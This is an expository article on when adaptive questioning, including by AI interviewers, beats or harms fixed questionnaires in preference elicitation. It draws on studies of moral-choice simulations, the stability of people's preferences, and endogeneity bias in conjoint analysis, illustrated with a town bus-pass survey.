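An AI interviewer that writes its own questions does two things at once. It chooses the next question in the light of the answers, and it uses questions that were never on the list. Let $B$ be the original bank of questions and $B'$ a larger bank that also contains everything the interviewer might ask. Write $F$ for the best value of a fixed questionnaire and $A$ for that of an adaptive policy, with the same number of questions. Then

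$$\frac{A(B')}{F(B)}=\frac{A(B')}{F(B')}\times\frac{F(B')}{F(B)}.$$

The ratio $A(B')/F(B')$ is the gain from adapting, and only this gain counts towards an adaptivity gap. The ratio $F(B')/F(B)$ is the gain from having more questions to choose from.

One example is the question about buses or the library, which closed the gap in the town's first survey. An interviewer who thought of it would do a third better than the original list, but so would a fixed list that included it. The whole improvement comes from the larger bank of questions, so the gain from adapting is a ratio of 1 (no improvement).

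New questions aren't always better. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading language models in which 29% of attempts to learn a user's preferences led to a response that suited the user less well than a generic one.

In a real interview, nobody can list every question the interviewer might have asked, so researchers can't calculate $F(B')$. They can estimate it with a two-stage trial. An AI interviewer first talks to one group of people, and the researchers turn its most useful questions into a fixed list. They then randomly assign new participants to the interviewer or the list, with equal time for each. If the interviewer still predicts people's later choices better, some of its advantage probably comes from adapting to the person, including asking follow-ups too specific for any fixed list.

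## When does adapting the questions do harm?

Adapting the questions to each person can also work worse than asking a fixed list. In theory, the best adaptive policy never does worse than the best fixed list, because asking the questions on that list regardless of the answers also counts as an adaptive policy.

But the questioner has to find that policy with a model of how people answer. If the model is wrong about the form of people's preferences or the noise in their answers, the policy that looks best under it may be worth less than a fixed list. Most models also assume that preferences stay the same during the survey and that answers don't depend on the order of the questions.

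Suppose a resident would pay at most £75 for the bus pass and says "no" to £80. The resident then remembers what parking costs, and the limit rises to £115. Binary search next asks about £40, £60 and £70, gets "yes" each time, and puts the limit between £70 and £80. The four answers are consistent, so the town has no reason to doubt them. A fixed list of £80, £40, £100 and £120 would get the answers "no", "yes", "yes" and "no". The town still wouldn't know the limit, but it could tell that something was wrong, because nobody with a fixed limit refuses £80 and accepts £100. Binary search is efficient because it skips questions whose answers it can infer from earlier ones, but those are the questions that can expose a mistake.

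### Simulated moral choices

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulates what happens when these assumptions fail. The simulated respondents choose between two cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. In the basic version, a respondent's utility is a weighted sum of each case's features. The number of features ranges from 3 to 15 and the number of comparisons from 5 to 50, with 50 respondents in each setting.

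They compared three ways of choosing the next pair:

- The *random* baseline ignores the answers.
- The *version-space* method fits a linear classifier to the answers so far. From 1,000 candidate pairs, it picks the one whose two cases are closest in estimated utility.
- The *Bayesian* method picks the candidate with the largest expected information gain.

The same kind of linear classifier then learned the weights from each set of answers, so differences in accuracy came from the questions alone. Accuracy is the share of 1,000 new comparisons on which the learned weights correctly predicted the respondent's choice.

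In the preference-change tests, respondents changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some kept only their most important feature or a random one, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. In the wrong-model tests, respondents used a small decision tree, let the weight of one feature depend on another (an *interaction*), or relied on features that the questioner couldn't see. The noise tests used either *response noise*, a random error added to the difference in utility, or *preference noise*, where the respondent draws slightly different weights for every question.

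| Departure from the assumptions | Accuracy compared with random pairs |
|---|---|
| None | Both active methods better |
| Early change of preferences, 5 features | Bayesian method soon better, version-space method slower to recover |
| Change after 20 or 30 comparisons, 10 features | Both often similar or worse |
| Decision tree, few features | Both similar or worse |
| Decision tree, many features | Bayesian method slightly better |
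| Few interactions, many features | Both better |
| Many hidden features | Little difference |
| Response noise | Bayesian method better, version-space method better only if the noise is small |
| Preference noise | Little difference, unless the noise is small |

Adapting the questions does the clearest harm when preferences change late. If respondents change after 30 of 50 comparisons, most of the answers reflect weights they no longer hold. This hurts random questioning too, but the active methods also use the old answers to choose new pairs, so for a while they select pairs that were close under the old weights but no longer are. Milder changes did much less damage. When respondents narrowed their attention to their four most important features instead of one, both active methods recovered and beat random pairs.

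The two kinds of noise differ partly in size. Under response noise, the error in the utility difference has standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pair. Under preference noise, each of the $d$ weights has variance $\sigma^2/d$, so for two cases whose features differ by the vector $\Delta$, the standard deviation is $\sigma\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sqrt d$. If feature values are spread evenly from 1 to 10, this is about $4\sigma$ for a typical pair, four times as much as under response noise with the same $\sigma$.

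A questioner can also reduce the effect of response noise by choosing cases that are almost equal in value but have very different features, because the error doesn't grow with the differences between features. This doesn't help with preference noise, which does grow with those differences. The version-space method selects cases only by how close their utilities are, which may be why it performs worse than the Bayesian method even with response noise.

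These results don't contradict the theory, because neither active method allowed for a change of preferences or for a decision tree. They also provide little evidence about the adaptivity gap, because the baseline was random pairs. Keswani and colleagues suggest, but didn't run, a comparison with a list of questions that were informative about earlier respondents. A good list of that kind should beat random pairs, so active learning might lose to it more often than it loses to random pairs in the table. They also call for studies in which people answer both actively chosen and random comparisons.

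### How stable are people's answers?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features reshuffled. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

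In the second study, participants gave their more common answer over 99% of the time on three easy pairs and between 86% and 88% of the time on three hard ones. Someone who gives one answer 86% of the time and the other 14% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions about 24% of the time ($2\times0.86\times0.14$). Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

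Participants don't seem to have been inconsistent out of haste, since they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one of the hard pairs, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Participants were least consistent when the two patients scored nearly the same under the weights estimated from all of a participant's answers. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these close calls are also the most informative about a person's weights. An adaptive survey that looks for close calls will therefore collect many of a respondent's least stable answers.

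That does no harm if each answer varies independently around fixed weights, as the logistic choice model assumes. The greater danger is that the weights change. To test for this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. For a simulated respondent who followed one rule without error, the figure was 88.6%. The researchers take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people change how they decide, but a person with constant weights who sometimes made mistakes would also score below 88.6%.

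*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It reports a similar study with eight patient features and 404 people analysed over three to five sessions. The models from a person's different sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Independent slips wouldn't produce that pattern.

People also changed in different ways. About half of the participants (196) belonged to two groups whose answers were fairly consistent and whose models came to rely on fewer features. They resembled the simulated respondents who simplified their preferences, but changed gradually. Another 153 gave inconsistent answers and shifted their weights considerably from session to session. Models trained on these people's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models of the 147 most stable participants.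 In three of four tests, the error rate for the inconsistent participants also rose significantly with the number of questions since training.

Most of the comparisons in this study were random and none depended on earlier answers, so the study measures how unstable people's answers are, but not how that instability would affect an adaptive survey. Most adaptive surveys finish in one sitting, so changes between sessions matter more for how long the results stay valid than for the choice of questions. Changes within a sitting are the concern for the choice of questions. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while they were reasoning about it. Two of them changed their minds about the relevance of a patient's dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

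If questions can change preferences, an adaptive survey changes different people in different ways. Suppose every price that residents see moves their limit a tenth of the way towards it. Two residents start with limits of £70 and £90. Binary search shows both of them £80, then shows £40 to the first and £120 to the second. Their limits end up at about £68 and £92, so the difference between them has grown from £20 to £24. A fixed list would distort the limits too, but it would move everyone towards the same prices. The town could also measure the effect by giving half the residents the list in a different order. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order to stop people from recognising repeated pairs, so their results don't show how much of the instability came from order.

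### Questions chosen from noisy answers

Adapting the questions can do harm even when preferences are stable and the model is right. One example comes from *conjoint analysis*, a market research method that estimates how much people value each feature of a product from their judgments of whole products. In one widely used adaptive version, respondents say how strongly they prefer one product to another, and the software picks pairs that look nearly equal in value given the answers so far. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, show that this rule can bias the estimates through *endogeneity*, which means that errors in earlier answers influence which questions come next.

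Suppose a resident values frequent buses at 6 points and night buses at 4. The town first asks how many points better a frequent service without night buses is than an infrequent one with them. The true answer is 2, but the resident's answer is equally likely to be 4 points too high or 4 points too low. The town then asks what one feature is worth by itself, and the resident answers exactly. The software chooses the feature that looks less valuable, judging by the first answer, because adding that feature seems to change the service's value least. The town then combines the two answers to work out the value of the other feature.

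| First answer | Second question | Estimate for frequent buses | Estimate for night buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Night buses | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 |
| −2 | Frequent buses | 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Average | | 8 | 6 |
| True value | | 6 | 4 |

Both estimates are 2 points too high on average. Whether the first answer is too high or too low, the town next measures the feature that the error made look less valuable, and the error inflates the estimate of the other. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* (2004) proves that both features have the same upward bias whenever the error averages zero, so the bias is proportionally larger for the less valuable feature (here 50% against 33%). If the town always asked about night buses second, the estimates for frequent buses would be 10 and 2, which average to the true value of 6.

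In a larger simulation with ten features worth about 50 points on average, the balancing rule raised the estimates by 4.2 points. Choosing questions without that rule produced an insignificant bias of 0.1 points. When Hauser and Toubia kept the adaptively chosen questions but drew new errors for the answers, the bias also disappeared, which confirms that it comes from the link between errors and questions.

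Balanced pairs also carry less information in this format. As shown earlier, the ratings model with Gaussian errors has a gap of exactly 1, so a rule that departs from the best fixed list can only lose information. If the two options in every pair are equal in value, the true answers are all zero and don't reveal how large the weights are. Hauser and Toubia estimate that the adaptive software was 26.5% less efficient than a fixed *orthogonal* design, in which the features vary independently.

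Hauser and Toubia also examined data from people who had evaluated laptop bags. Eighty respondents answered adaptive questions and 88 answered a fixed orthogonal list. The adaptive estimates were 42% larger on average, and the implied value of a handle was $27.91, compared with $15.54 from the fixed list. Bias from question selection probably isn't the only cause of such a large difference. The groups contained different people, and earlier researchers had suggested that respondents try to use the whole answer scale even when two products are nearly equal. Hauser and Toubia consider the bias modest, about as large as ordinary response error.

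### A reply from the likelihood principle

Liu, Otter and Allenby answered the objection in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007). Their argument rests on the *likelihood principle*, which holds that everything the data reveal about the unknown weights is in the likelihood, the probability of the data for each possible set of weights. For an adaptive survey with questions $q_i$, answers $a_i$ and weights $w$, this probability is

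$$\prod_i p(q_i\mid\text{earlier questions and answers})\;p(a_i\mid q_i,w).$$

The first factor describes how the software chooses questions. It doesn't contain $w$, so it cancels when the analyst applies Bayes' rule. The analyst can therefore ignore how the software chose the questions and compute the posterior as if they had been fixed in advance.

In the bus example, the town can avoid the bias if it knows that no resident values a feature at more than 10 points. If the first answer gives a difference of 6 and the second values night buses at 4, the true difference is either 2 or 10, so frequent buses are worth 6 or 14. If the answers are instead −2 and then 6 for frequent buses, night buses are worth 4 or 12. In each case, both candidates are equally likely to produce the answers. The 10-point limit rules out the higher one, so the town always recovers the true values of 6 and 4. Without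 that knowledge, the best it can do is average the candidates, which gives 10 for frequent buses in the first case and 8 for night buses in the second, the same biased estimates as before.

So the bias and the reply are both correct. Hauser and Toubia ask what happens on average if a person with given weights repeats the survey many times, while Liu and co-authors ask what to conclude from one set of answers. The reply holds under these conditions:

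- The analysis has to include every answer that influenced the choice of questions. In Hauser and Toubia's first simulation, respondents also rated the importance of each feature directly. The software used these ratings to choose questions, but the estimates left them out.
- The model of the answers has to be right. If people stretch their answers to fill the scale, or if one question changes the answer to the next, the second factor in the likelihood is wrong.
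- The prior has to match the respondents. Posterior averages are then correct on average over the people surveyed, though not for each person separately.

The reply concerns only estimation. It doesn't recover the efficiency that balanced pairs lose or help someone who analyses adaptive data with a method that ignores the prior.

### Using the data again

Data from an adaptive survey are also less useful to other analysts. Keswani and colleagues, citing a 2019 paper by Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, say that data from active learning are tied to the model that chose them and may generalise poorly. In the bus pass survey, binary search asks about £120 only if a resident has said "yes" to £80. If the town later suspects that some residents agree to any price just to be polite, it can't check how often people with low limits say "yes" to £120, because it never asked them.

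Adapting the questions also makes it harder to compare or pool respondents. In the two-feature example, the second question measures a feature directly only for people who seem to value it less than the other one. Suppose each feature's value is spread evenly between 2 and 10 points across the population, and nobody makes errors. Each feature is worth 6 points on average, but answers to the second question average only 4.67, because each person reports the lower of their two values. An analyst who treats those answers as a random sample will underestimate the value of both features.

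The laptop bag data suggest how much this can matter. The appendix estimates the value of a handle, in points, by averaging separate estimates for each person and by fitting one model to everyone's answers together:

| Questions | Average of individual estimates | One model for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.0 | 29.3 |
| Adaptive | 55.5 | 16.4 |

The choice of method hardly matters with the fixed list, but with adaptive questions one method gives more than three times the value of the other. Hauser and Toubia found in simulations that *hierarchical* models, which pull each person's estimate towards the population average, can inherit the downward bias. By the likelihood argument, a correct hierarchical model would avoid this if it included every answer used to choose later questions.

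### Safeguards and their cost

The best-tested remedy is a different rule for choosing questions. *Polyhedral* methods track all the weights that fit the answers so far and ask about the direction in which these weights are most uncertain, instead of looking for pairs of equal value. Hauser and Toubia report a bias of at most 1% for such methods when respondents rate pairs, compared with 6.6% for the balancing software. In two tests with people, polyhedral questions performed as well or better. When respondents choose a product instead of rating pairs, adaptive polyhedral questions showed no significant relative bias and were 3% more efficient than a fixed list. This suggests that adapting itself wasn't the main problem.

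For unstable preferences, Keswani and colleagues propose discarding early answers or giving them less weight. They also suggest letting the model include interactions or decision trees. They didn't test these remedies, and most of them require the questioner to know beforehand which assumption will fail. For example, discarding early answers wastes good data if the respondent's preferences are stable.

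Starting with a common core of fixed questions requires fewer assumptions and may lose little precision. If the town can ask ten questions about the bus pass, binary search narrows a resident's limit to a range of 16p. If everyone first answers the same three questions, at £40, £80 and £120, the other seven narrow it to a range of 31p. The town can then count the answers to those three questions over the whole sample and repeat the questions in later years. Repeating one of them at the end would also have identified the resident who remembered the cost of parking.

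Including some random questions helps to detect a wrong model. If the model predicts 80% of a respondent's answers to ten random pairs, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, too large to conclude much about that person. Over 400 respondents it falls to about 0.6 points, small enough to check whether the model predicts random pairs as well as it should. The random pairs also give later analysts a sample that no model selected. The studies described here didn't measure how much a common core or a share of random questions improves the results. The closest evidence is a test cited by Hauser and Toubia, in which replacing a third of the balanced questions with polyhedral ones made no significant difference.
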